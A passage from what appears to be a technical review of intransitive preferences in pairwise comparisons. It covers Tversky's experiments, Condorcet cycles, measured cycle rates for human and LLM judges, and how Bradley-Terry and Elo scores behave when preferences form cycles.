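| 60% | 69.2% | 22% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2% |

A cycle rate of 20% could come from a confused judge or from a consistent one comparing answers of similar quality. The raw rate means little until it is compared with the rate that noise alone would produce, given the estimated win rates.

Under strong stochastic transitivity, independent votes on three answers can form cycles at most 25% of the time. A rate reliably above that is evidence against both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, but it doesn't prove that preferences are intransitive, because weak stochastic transitivity allows up to 50%. The rate reaches 50% when A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time.

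Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely whatever the scores, so a clear excess of one direction counts against the model even when the total number of cycles looks unremarkable.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why noisy cycles are weak evidence that a judge is bad. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood by exactly the size of the reward gap, so when two answers have nearly equal rewards, either verdict is almost equally likely. A cycle among three answers is therefore unsurprising when their rewards are similar, but needs an explanation when they are very different.

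Counting cycles gets less useful as the number of answers grows. Tversky relays a result by H. William Morrison: when a judge compares every pair among $k$ answers once, the largest possible share of cyclic triples is

$$\frac{k+1}{4(k-2)}$$

for an odd number of answers. That is 100% for three answers, 50% for five and 29% for 21. The limit is 25%, so with many answers the most intransitive judge imaginable has hardly more cycles than someone flipping a coin.

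The number of cycles also depends on which judgment is wrong. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), describe a ranking of 102 items with a single reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, and 100 if they are the first and the last.

### Different attributes for different pairs

Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce cycles that were not noise. He began with an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer picks the candidate with the higher IQ if the difference is more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose the candidates are:

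| Candidate | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

A beats B and B beats C on experience, but C beats A on IQ. The employer makes no errors, and the rule seems sensible. On IQ alone, A would tie with B and B with C, as in Luce's coffee example, but experience turns those ties into preferences that run against the IQ order. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, names multiple criteria and imperfect discrimination as conditions that give rise to intransitivity, and this rule has both.

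To test the idea, Tversky offered students pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five. From gamble $a$ to gamble $e$, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from \$5.00 to \$4.00. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He expected some students to choose by prize when the gambles were neighbours and by probability when they were far apart.

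From 18 students he selected eight whose early choices fitted this pattern, and each then judged every pair 20 times over five weeks. One student chose $a$ over $b$ 75% of the time, $b$ over $c$ 85%, $c$ over $d$ 80% and $d$ over $e$ 85%, but chose $a$ over $e$ only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. Another student described choosing in this way but, when asked whether it might lead to intransitivity, answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

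The cycles depended heavily on the spacing of the options. In a new group of 36 students, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability. In a second experiment, 15 selected students chose between college applicants, judging each pair three times. Based on the majority choice for each pair, 30.7% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 19.9% that noise would be expected to produce if the students had been weakly transitive.

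Tversky also proved that cycles can arise without thresholds. Suppose a judge compares two options attribute by attribute, turns each difference into an advantage for one side, and adds up the advantages. With three or more attributes, this procedure guarantees transitive preferences only if every advantage is proportional to the difference, in which case scoring each option separately would give the same preferences. If a large gap in accuracy counts for more than two gaps half its size, for example, some set of options will produce a cycle.

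He thought people were more likely to compare options attribute by attribute when they saw the options' attributes together than when they saw one whole option at a time. Annotators who read two answers side by side can easily do this, checking the facts in both and then the tone of both. Their judgments may still contain few cycles, since most pairs of answers are not carefully spaced to produce them.

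### Majorities without a ranking

A group can have cyclic preferences when none of its members do. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose three annotators rank three answers:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three annotators rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority has no consistent ranking even though each annotator does. Adding annotators won't remove the cycle if opinion is evenly divided among these three rankings. These preferences are intransitive in the sense that matters for a reward model, because the choice probabilities form a cycle.

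The share of cyclic vote triples depends on how the developer assigns pairs to annotators. It is 33%, with almost all cycles in one direction, when the annotator for each pair is separately drawn at random, and zero when the same annotator judges all three pairs. Giving some annotators all three pairs would therefore help a developer distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency in one annotator's judgments.

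The same thing happens when the voters are metrics. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied published results for language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. These are the figures for three models on formal logic, where higher accuracy is better and lower time and length are better:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
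| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles of this kind in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That number makes cycles seem more common than they are. For each subject, the researchers searched every trio of models under every trio of six metrics, and counted the subject if they found even one cycle. In a separate test with three models and three metrics at a time, the majorities were transitive in 98.3% of cases, compared with 94.4% for random rankings. But four of the six metrics in that test were versions of accuracy, which tend to agree. When the three metrics were accuracy, time and length, and three to nine models were compared, 81% of cases were transitive.

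An AI judge that scores answers on several qualities could create such cycles if a developer picked the answer in each pair that scored higher on most qualities. Averaging the scores avoids this because it gives each answer a single score. Averaging ranks also prevents cycles, but adding another option can then reverse the order of two existing ones. Gordienko and colleagues saw such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

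### Cycles from the order of presentation

Many AI judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge can't tell three answers apart and always picks the one shown first. If the pairs appear as A then B, B then C, and C then A, the verdicts form a cycle even though the judge has no preference. If the order within each pair is random, 25% of triples are cyclic. If the developer always shows the answers in alphabetical order, the same judge produces a transitive ranking that reflects only that order, so an absence of cycles isn't evidence of good judgment.

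In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges to compare answers from other language models. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Some cycles remained, and they conclude that position bias contributes substantially but is not the only cause. Sampling noise can't explain much of the remaining cycles, because they used the probabilities the judge gave to the two answers instead of single sampled verdicts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common when the three models being compared were about equally good.

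If a developer instead counts a verdict that changes with the order of the options as a tie, most inconsistencies stop being cycles. Brocai and Becker did this with six small judges and found almost no strict cycles. Most of the inconsistencies they found were ties that were not transitive.

Showing both orders also lets us measure the position bias. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) splits each comparison into a preference, which changes sign when the two items swap places, and a position bias, which doesn't. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.49, is the preference for A, and half their difference, 0.90, is the advantage of coming first. Without the bias, A would win 62% of the time.

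### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that Tversky's experiment does not show that individual people have intransitive preferences, although researchers have cited it as proof for decades. Their reason is that one person over several weeks can behave like Condorcet's group. In their example, an adviser teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always meets a student at the location nearest to where she is teaching that day. Over many meetings she chooses location A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, but on any given day her preferences have a clear order.

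They therefore assume that a person holds some transitive ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. This mixture model still limits the choice probabilities. Whenever someone's ranking puts C above A, it must also put B above A or C above B. So the chance of preferring C to A can't exceed the sum of the other two chances, which gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)+P(B \text{ beats } C)-P(A \text{ beats } C)\le 1 .$$

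If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate this inequality. The two-thirds cycle just satisfies the inequality, but a cycle with three larger majorities would violate it.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against these inequalities. Six of his eight students broke at least one, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. The student with the 75%, 85%, 80%, 85% and 15% figures broke six of the 20 inequalities, but by amounts small enough that chance could explain them ($p=0.34$). Tversky had selected the eight students because they seemed intransitive, though he argued that this had no bearing on whether any particular student was consistently intransitive.

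Statisticians disagree about Tversky's original test as well. Regenwetter and colleagues cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which used the correct distribution and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. A Bayesian analysis from 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't include mixtures of rankings.

In a replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, 18 unscreened people judged three sets of gambles, choosing 20 times between the gambles in each pair. Two of the 54 resulting datasets, both from the same person, violated the inequalities significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. Cycle counts did not reliably show which datasets would fail. The two that failed had 29 and 46 cyclic triples out of 200, while some datasets compatible with transitive preferences had more than 50.

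The researchers estimate that their test would detect 77% of violations, but they calculated this using choice probabilities drawn at random from the whole region outside the limits. A person who follows Tversky's rule only some of the time could be much closer to the limits and harder to detect. The researchers also attribute some apparent intransitivity to forced choice. People who are indifferent but must choose do so almost at random, which produces noisy cycles, so the researchers recommend letting people declare a tie.

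*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) disputes the assumption that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. The test uses only the overall proportions for each pair, which can hide intransitivity. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of days, and has the opposite cycle on the other half. Each option then beats each of the others exactly 50% of the time. These proportions satisfy every inequality in the test, although the person's preferences are never transitive.

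Birnbaum's *A Comparison of Two Stochastic Mixture Models of Choice* describes an alternative model, which assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of questions and that errors are independent. Repeating each question within the block reveals the error rate. If the rate is 10% on every pair, a transitive person gives cyclic answers 9% of the time in a given round, but gives the same cycle in both of two rounds less than 1% of the time. A truly intransitive person repeats the cycle 53% of the time. Annotators could likewise answer each of the three pairs twice, which would take six judgments per triple.

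In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) object that Birnbaum's statistical tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that the tests' results don't replicate within the same person. Even so, the two sides hold similar views of Tversky's explanation. Birnbaum (2010) found few people in his experiments whose choices fitted any rule of the kind Tversky proposed.

The dispute matters less for reward models than for psychology, because a single score cannot represent a majority cycle, whether the cycle comes from intransitive people or from transitive people who disagree with each other.

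### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) measures how strongly judgments depart from a ranking, which a yes-or-no test for intransitivity ignores. Its method, the Hodge decomposition, splits a set of pairwise comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Comparing the data with the Bradley-Terry model requires applying the decomposition to log-odds.

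For three answers it takes only a little arithmetic. Let $Y_{AB}$ be the log-odds that A beats B, and add the log-odds around the loop:

$$c=\frac{Y_{AB}+Y_{BC}+Y_{CA}}{3} .$$

If scores explain the data perfectly, the reward gaps around the loop sum to zero and so $c$ is zero. Otherwise, $c$ is the cyclic part of each comparison in the loop, and subtracting it leaves the ranking part.

Take the judges with rates of 60%, 60% and 55%. Their log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C, and −0.20 for C over A, so $c$ is 0.20. Subtracting it leaves gaps of 0.20 between A and B, 0.20 between B and C, and 0.40 between A and C, which match the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. The table compares this case with four others:

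| A beats B, and B beats C | A beats C | Ranking part, each step | Cyclic part | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 0.41 | 0 | Transitive |
| 70% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.20 | Transitive |
| 60% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Transitive |
| 60% | 45% | 0.07 | 0.34 | Cyclic |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.69 | Cyclic |

A cyclic part can exist without any intransitive majority. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov work out the thresholds for three answers separated by two equal steps in score. Strong stochastic transitivity holds as long as the cyclic part is less than half a step, and the majorities form a cycle only when it is more than two steps. In between, the order of the answers is clear, but a single score gets the sizes of the gaps wrong.

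As the number of answers grows, cycles make up most of the possible structure. Pairwise comparisons of ten answers have 45 dimensions, of which nine belong to the ranking and 36 to cycles. Jiang and colleagues also distinguish cycles among three items from longer loops that contain no such triangles. If all the inconsistency is in three-item cycles, a ranking may be reliable overall but not in its details. For example, people might have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

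The decomposition doesn't remove noise by itself. With 100 votes on each pair, the cyclic part of 0.20 in the 60%, 60% and 55% case has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could be due to chance. With one vote per pair, as in most preference datasets, the log-odds are infinite, so the decomposition can't be computed. Coding each vote as +1 or −1 gives finite numbers, but the cyclic part is then one-third even when the votes contain no cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and A beats C.

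## How often do people and AI judges give cyclic judgments?

Published rates of intransitive judgments range from zero to more than 80%. Much of that spread arises because some researchers also count ties that don't fit a ranking, while others count only strict cycles. When AI judges see each pair of answers in both orders, usually fewer than 3% of triples form strict cycles. For people, there are votes comparing whole language models, but there seems to be no published rate for single annotators comparing answers.

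### What a dataset needs

Most preference datasets, such as HelpSteer2, can't contain a cycle because they have only two answers per prompt. A cycle takes at least three answers and a judgment on every pair. UltraFeedback has more than two answers per prompt, but GPT-4 gave each answer a score, and sorting by score always produces a ranking. Asking annotators to rank several answers at once also hides cycles. Some researchers build cycles into a dataset on purpose, but such data can't show how common cycles are. For example, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) creates cycles by switching between UltraFeedback's criteria from one pair to the next.

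A dataset for measuring cyclic judgments needs more than one vote on each pair of answers, because single votes are noisy. It takes about 100 votes to tell a 60% majority from an even split, so the three pairs in one triple of answers could need 300. The dataset should also record which answer came first and who judged each pair, so that researchers can check for position bias and disagreement between annotators.

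### Sushi, jokes and films

Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, counted cycles of three items in several public datasets of human preferences. They pooled everyone's choices and treated the more frequent winner of each pair as the preferred item.

| Dataset | Items | Records | Cyclic loops | Items in at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
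| Sushi, small menu | 10 | 100,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Sushi, large menu | 100 | 25,000 | 26.87% | 92 |
| Jokes | 100 | 891,404 | 1.77% | 97 |
| Films | 1,682 | 139,982 | 0.19% | 1,130 |
| Election candidates | 16 | 44,298 | 0.44% | 6 |

The two sushi datasets suggest that many of these cycles are noise. The small menu has more than 2,000 records per pair and no cycles. The large menu has only about five records per pair and the highest cycle rate of the five datasets. If 55% of people prefer one kind of sushi to another, a majority of five randomly chosen voters will prefer the less popular kind 41% of the time. Some of the large menu's cycles may be real, since it probably also has more kinds that are equally popular, but five votes per pair are too few to tell which.

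The 26.87% figure is also hard to interpret. Duan and colleagues divide by the number of directed loops, and each triple has two when all pairs have been compared. If every pair among 100 items has a clear winner, at most 25.8% of triples can be cyclic. Each cycle runs in only one direction, so the rate could not exceed 12.9%. The higher figure must come from missing or tied pairs, or from a different way of counting. The film data have even larger gaps, with about one record for every ten possible pairs.

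If the cycles were stable, a model that can represent them should predict new choices better. Duan and colleagues' model, which can represent cycles, predicted 65.9% of held-out choices correctly on the large sushi menu, compared with 65.8% for Bradley-Terry. The difference is well within the variation between test runs.

### Votes on AI models

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined seven sets of human votes between AI models. Five came from Chatbot Arena and covered text, images, vision and web search. The other two compared image and video generators. Strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley-Terry model requires, failed in all seven. Four contained a majority cycle, but every set had one model that beat each of the others.

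The majorities in these cycles can be tiny. Among eight image generators, labeled A to H, B beat D in 52% of votes, D beat C in 52%, and C beat B in 51%. Distinguishing a 52% majority from an even split would take about 2,400 votes, and a 51% majority would take about 9,600. In the published win rates, this is the only clear cycle among the 56 possible triples. Model A beat each of the others with 60% to 74% of the vote, so the cycle doesn't affect which model is best.

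For three of the seven sets, Gharat and colleagues required only one vote on each pair of models, so some of the cycles in those sets may be based on very little evidence. The cycle they cite from an early Chatbot Arena collection is among three weak models, while GPT-4 beat every other model. Gharat and colleagues also chose which models to include, partly based on whether prices were available, so a larger selection might not have had a single winner.

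Voters can prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A overall without having cyclic preferences among the answers to any one prompt. This would happen if they all ranked the models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on poetry and C, A, B on history, with equal numbers of prompts on each subject. A reward model scores answers to one prompt, so a developer can't use these votes to estimate how often preferences among those answers will be intransitive.

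Measuring cycles in individual annotators' judgments would help. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using cycles to check whether an annotator is consistent. The usual check is to have the annotator judge some items twice, which takes extra work, whereas cycles can show up in judgments the annotator has to make anyway. The paper points out that the annotator has to keep to the same criterion for this to work. An annotator could prefer sentence A to B and B to C for their grammar, but C to A for its fluency, without misjudging either quality. Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually judge overall quality, so they can switch criteria in this way.

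### Ties that break transitivity

There are many more measurements for AI judges, but most of them count inconsistencies that involve ties as well as strict cycles. With three answers and three possible verdicts on each pair, there are 27 combinations. Thirteen of them fit a ranking that allows ties. Of the other 14, only two are strict cycles. In six, A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C. In the last six, two pairs tie and the third has a winner. Luce's coffee drinker, who can't taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar, would give verdicts like these last six without being inconsistent.

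The rate can depend heavily on which violations are counted. If a judge picks at random among "A", "B" and "tie", 52% of triples break transitivity but only 7% are strict cycles.

Xu and colleagues count all 14 combinations in their main results. They used the answers of 20 language models to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, and counted a tie when the judge's probability of preferring one answer, averaged over the two orders, was between 47.5% and 52.5%. The table shows how often a triple of answers broke transitivity, with and without this tie rule.

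| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best one far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Top two close, worst one far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo when ties are included, but it has the lower rate of intransitivity in two of the four rows when they are excluded. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of AI judges in triage, summarizes earlier research as showing that intransitivity is common and gets worse with weaker judges. Xu and colleagues' results fit that summary only when ties are included.

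GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts depended mostly on which answer came first. On over 96% of prompts, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Averaging the two orders gave a result close to 50%, which the rule counted as a tie. The low number of strict cycles isn't evidence of good judgment either. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, decided the remaining verdicts, and a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle.

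GPT-4-Turbo was much less affected. Even when all three models were close, there were 217 prompts out of 805 where none of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers, and only one of those prompts had a violation. The other 67 violations came from prompts where at least one verdict changed with the order. Very little intransitivity therefore remains when there is no position bias.

There were no cycles among the 1,140 possible trios of models when several judgments were averaged, and one when a single judgment in a random order was used instead. The win rates still weren't fully consistent with giving each model a single score. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even against each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

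### Reasoning and tie options

Xu and colleagues also tried changing the judge's instructions, using the three closely matched models. A checklist of things to look for reduced the violations only from 68 to 64. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before its verdict made its choices less dependent on order, but the violations rose to 153. Without the rule for near-even verdicts, violations rose from 23 to 47. A judge that writes an explanation may pick out a different quality in each pair, as Tversky's employer did with intelligence and experience, though the experiment doesn't test this.

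When the reasoning judge was allowed to declare ties, violations fell slightly, from 153 to 144, under the rule that treats near-even verdicts as ties, but rose from 47 to 92 without that rule. The two counts without the rule aren't really comparable, because the judge's own ties can break transitivity in 12 additional ways. Regenwetter and colleagues recommended a tie option to reduce cycles caused by noise in people's judgments. That advice can still be right, because strict cycles may become rarer even as total violations increase.

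### Counting answers instead of triples

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report by far the highest rates. They had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max compare seven language models' answers to each AlpacaEval question, and found that an average of 68% of the answers were involved in intransitive judgments. When the judge could declare ties, the average rose to 77%.

The method draws an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair, and arrows both ways for a tie. A verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie. The method then finds groups of three or more answers in which you can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows, leaving out groups where every pair is tied. The rate is the share of answers that belong to one of the remaining groups.

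A single reversed judgment can put all seven answers in a group. Suppose a judge ranks them perfectly from A to G, except that G beats A. Only five of the 35 triples are cyclic, but the arrows lead from any answer to any other, so the rate is 100%. The rate is also 100% for a judge who ties each answer with its neighbour and gets every other pair right, although that judge has no strict cycles. Duan and colleagues' joke data show the same effect in people: 1.8% of loops were cyclic, but 97% of jokes were in at least one cycle.

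The measure is still useful for comparing judges on the same answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 82%. Yu and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, once with all of them and once without the fifth or so that conflicted with a ranking of the answers by number of wins. Filtering out those verdicts lowered the average rate from 64% to 51%, while removing a random fifth made little difference. But agreement with human majorities rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so a judge can apparently become much more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

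In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) counted triples of UltraFeedback answers in which A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. They found this in 10.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B. When the judges considered only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. They also mention testing HelpSteer2 but give no rate for it, and it has only two answers per prompt, so there are no triples to test.

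Noise could explain both overall rates. If three answers are evenly spaced in quality, a Bradley-Terry judge who picks the better of two neighbours 75% of the time will give cyclic judgments on 11% of such triples. If the judge picks the better neighbour 80% of the time, the rate falls to 7.5%. The larger Llama model may simply be better at telling answers apart.

### Newer and larger judges

The most recent rates are from September 2026. Brocai and Becker had two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, compare texts that people had already graded. Neither model produced any strict cycles. In at most 0.8% of triples, A beat B and B beat C, but A tied with C. In another 10% to 14%, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Brocai and Becker argue that this second pattern can be legitimate, since the difference between A and C may be large enough to notice even if the two smaller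 differences are not.

Across the six judges, the rate of violations had a correlation of 0.93 with how often verdicts changed with the order of the texts. The violation rate was a poor guide to how well a judge's rankings matched the human grades. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, had far more violations than GPT-5.4-nano, but its match with the human grades was not significantly worse. This is consistent with the small gain in accuracy that Yu and colleagues got from their filtered data.

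These texts were not answers from language models, and there seem to be no published rates for the strongest models of late 2026. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures strict cycles separately for each document, which could show whether a judge with a low average cycle rate still handles a few documents badly.

More capable language models also gave fewer cycles when choosing between states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Among 23 models available by early 2025, the rate fell below 1% for the largest. This may be partly because the larger models were more decisive, which leaves less room for cycles caused by noise. The options also differed much more than two competent answers to the same prompt usually do, so this result doesn't imply a similarly low rate when models compare answers.

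### The rates compared

The next table puts the measurements together. "Both orders" means that the judge saw each pair twice, with the options in different positions.

| Judges and material | Rate | Unit counted | Ties | Answer order | Noise estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues: people on sushi, jokes, films and candidates | 0–26.9% | Loops of three in pooled choices | Left out | Not reported | No |
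| Gharat and colleagues: people on AI models | 4 of 7 datasets | Datasets with a majority cycle | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Xu and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Triples of answers | Near-even verdicts | Both orders | No |
| The same judge | 0.2–2.9% | Triples of answers | None | Both orders | No |
| Xu and colleagues: GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Triples of answers | Near-even verdicts | Both orders | No |
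| The same judge | 0.2–2.0% | Triples of answers | None | Both orders | No |
| Tripathi and colleagues: Llama 3 on UltraFeedback | 7.6–10.8% | Triples of answers | A tie between A and C is a violation | Varied | No |
| Yu and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Max | 68% | Answers in an intransitive group | Verdicts that change with order | Both orders | No |
| The same judge with a tie option | 77% | Answers in an intransitive group | Declared ties as well | Both orders | No |
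| Brocai and Becker: GPT-5.4-nano and mini | 0% | Strict cycles among three texts | Verdicts that change with order | Both orders | Only through changes with order |
| The same judges | 9.9–13.8% | All violations among three texts | Verdicts that change with order | Both orders | Only through changes with order |
| Largest language models on states of the world | Under 1% | Sampled triples | Forced choice | Both orders | No |

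None of these studies compares its rate of cycles with the rate a noisy but transitive judge would produce, so none of the rates can be read as the share of preferences that are truly intransitive. Xu and colleagues avoided the noise of sampled verdicts, but not errors from the wording of the instructions or the order of the answers.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model may switch between several orders of preference, each of them transitive, and that pooling its choices then produces cycles. A single AI judge would then resemble Condorcet's three voters. Because these cycles would not come from noise, asking the judge more often would not remove them from its average verdicts, and a developer would have to find out what makes it switch.

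## What does a single score do with cyclic preferences, and what can replace it?

The published rates don't establish how often people's preferences form real cycles. When preferences do form a cycle, a Bradley-Terry model still gives every answer a single score, and the resulting ranking can depend on which pairs the developer compared most often. Models that give each answer several numbers can represent a cycle. They have also beaten Bradley-Terry reward models on ordinary benchmarks, but probably not because they can represent cycles.

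### How sampling decides the ranking

Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. If a developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair, every answer wins half of its comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 per vote, whereas a model that predicted the true rates would have a loss of 0.611.

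Now suppose the developer compares A and B ten times as often as the other two pairs. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. C meets A and B equally often and wins half of those comparisons overall, so its score lies midway between theirs. If A leads B by $d$, the condition for A is

$$10\,\sigma(d)+\sigma(d/2)=10\times 0.7+0.3=7.3,$$

which gives a gap of about 0.71. The model now predicts that A beats B 67% of the time, which is close to the truth. It also predicts that A beats C 59% of the time, when the real figure is 30%.

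Other sampling schedules produce other rankings from the same judges:

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 | B, A, C |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | C, B, A |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | A, B, C |

Collecting more votes on the same schedule would only make the developer more certain of the ranking. A policy trained on the scores would exaggerate the ranking. With the scores in the second row, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes the three answers equally often, the best policy writes A 97% of the time, even though judges prefer C to A by more than two to one.

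Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved a general version of this for Elo ratings, which move in small steps towards the Bradley-Terry scores. They call a set of ratings final if the next game leaves it unchanged on average. A fixed schedule that links all the players, directly or through others, has exactly one set of final ratings. But if the log-odds of A beating C don't always equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C, at least two schedules have different final ratings.

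The proof uses schedules with no loops, so only one chain of comparisons connects any two players. The final gap between their scores is the sum of the log-odds along that chain. In the example, A leads B by 0.85 if the two meet directly but trails B by 1.69 if they are linked only through C.

The theorem applies whenever the log-odds don't add up, even without a cycle. The judges in the first section preferred A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 55%. If the developer compares A with each of the others but never compares B with C, A scores 0.41 above B and 0.20 above C. C therefore ranks above B, although judges prefer B to C.

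In reward modelling, most answers appear in only one comparison, so the schedule would matter through how often different kinds of answer are paired. If judges tended to prefer detailed answers to friendly ones, friendly ones to brief ones, and brief ones to detailed ones, a reward model's ranking of the three styles would depend on which styles the developer paired most often. Developers influence this when, for example, they pair the best and worst of several sampled answers, as Qwen2's developers did.

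### Failures without a cycle

A single score can also rank the wrong answer first when the preferences are transitive. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games in which the first player narrowly beats both of the others, and the second beats the third by a wide margin. For example, A might beat B and C 55% of the time each, while B beats C 95% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time.

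This happens because Bradley-Terry scores rank players by their average win rate when all pairs are equally likely to meet, a theorem from *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025). Here A wins 55% of its games, while B wins 70% because C is an easy opponent for it. If A beats both others with probability $\gamma$ and B beats C with probability $\delta$, B overtakes A whenever $\delta > 3\gamma - 1$. With $\gamma$ at 55%, any $\delta$ above 65% is enough.

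Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. B is the better choice against an opponent drawn at random, but a majority prefers A to each alternative. Strong stochastic transitivity would rule out the conflict, since A would have to beat C at least as often as B does. Tang and colleagues found that even under this condition, Elo can rank players in the wrong order if some pairs meet much more often than others.

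They also tested whether the Bradley-Terry model fits real data. They split each dataset in two, estimated ratings from one half, and fitted the model again on the other half with the two players' earlier ratings as extra inputs. If Bradley-Terry were true, these inputs could improve the fit only by chance. The test rejected the model for all eight datasets, which covered chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game Renju, the card game Hearthstone and votes from Chatbot Arena. For Chatbot Arena, they used different extra inputs because the first ones revealed no significant misfit.

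A rejection can occur even when a dataset contains no cycles. The players' skills changed over time, for instance, and with 1.5 million votes even a slight misfit becomes statistically significant. It is more useful to know whether a richer model predicts better, so Tang and colleagues had several rating systems predict each game before updating on its result. The next table gives the average loss for five of the datasets. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for every game would score 0.693. The last two columns are for systems that can represent cycles, one that gives each player a vector of several numbers and one that keeps a separate win rate for every pair.

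| Data | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Vectors | Separate rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
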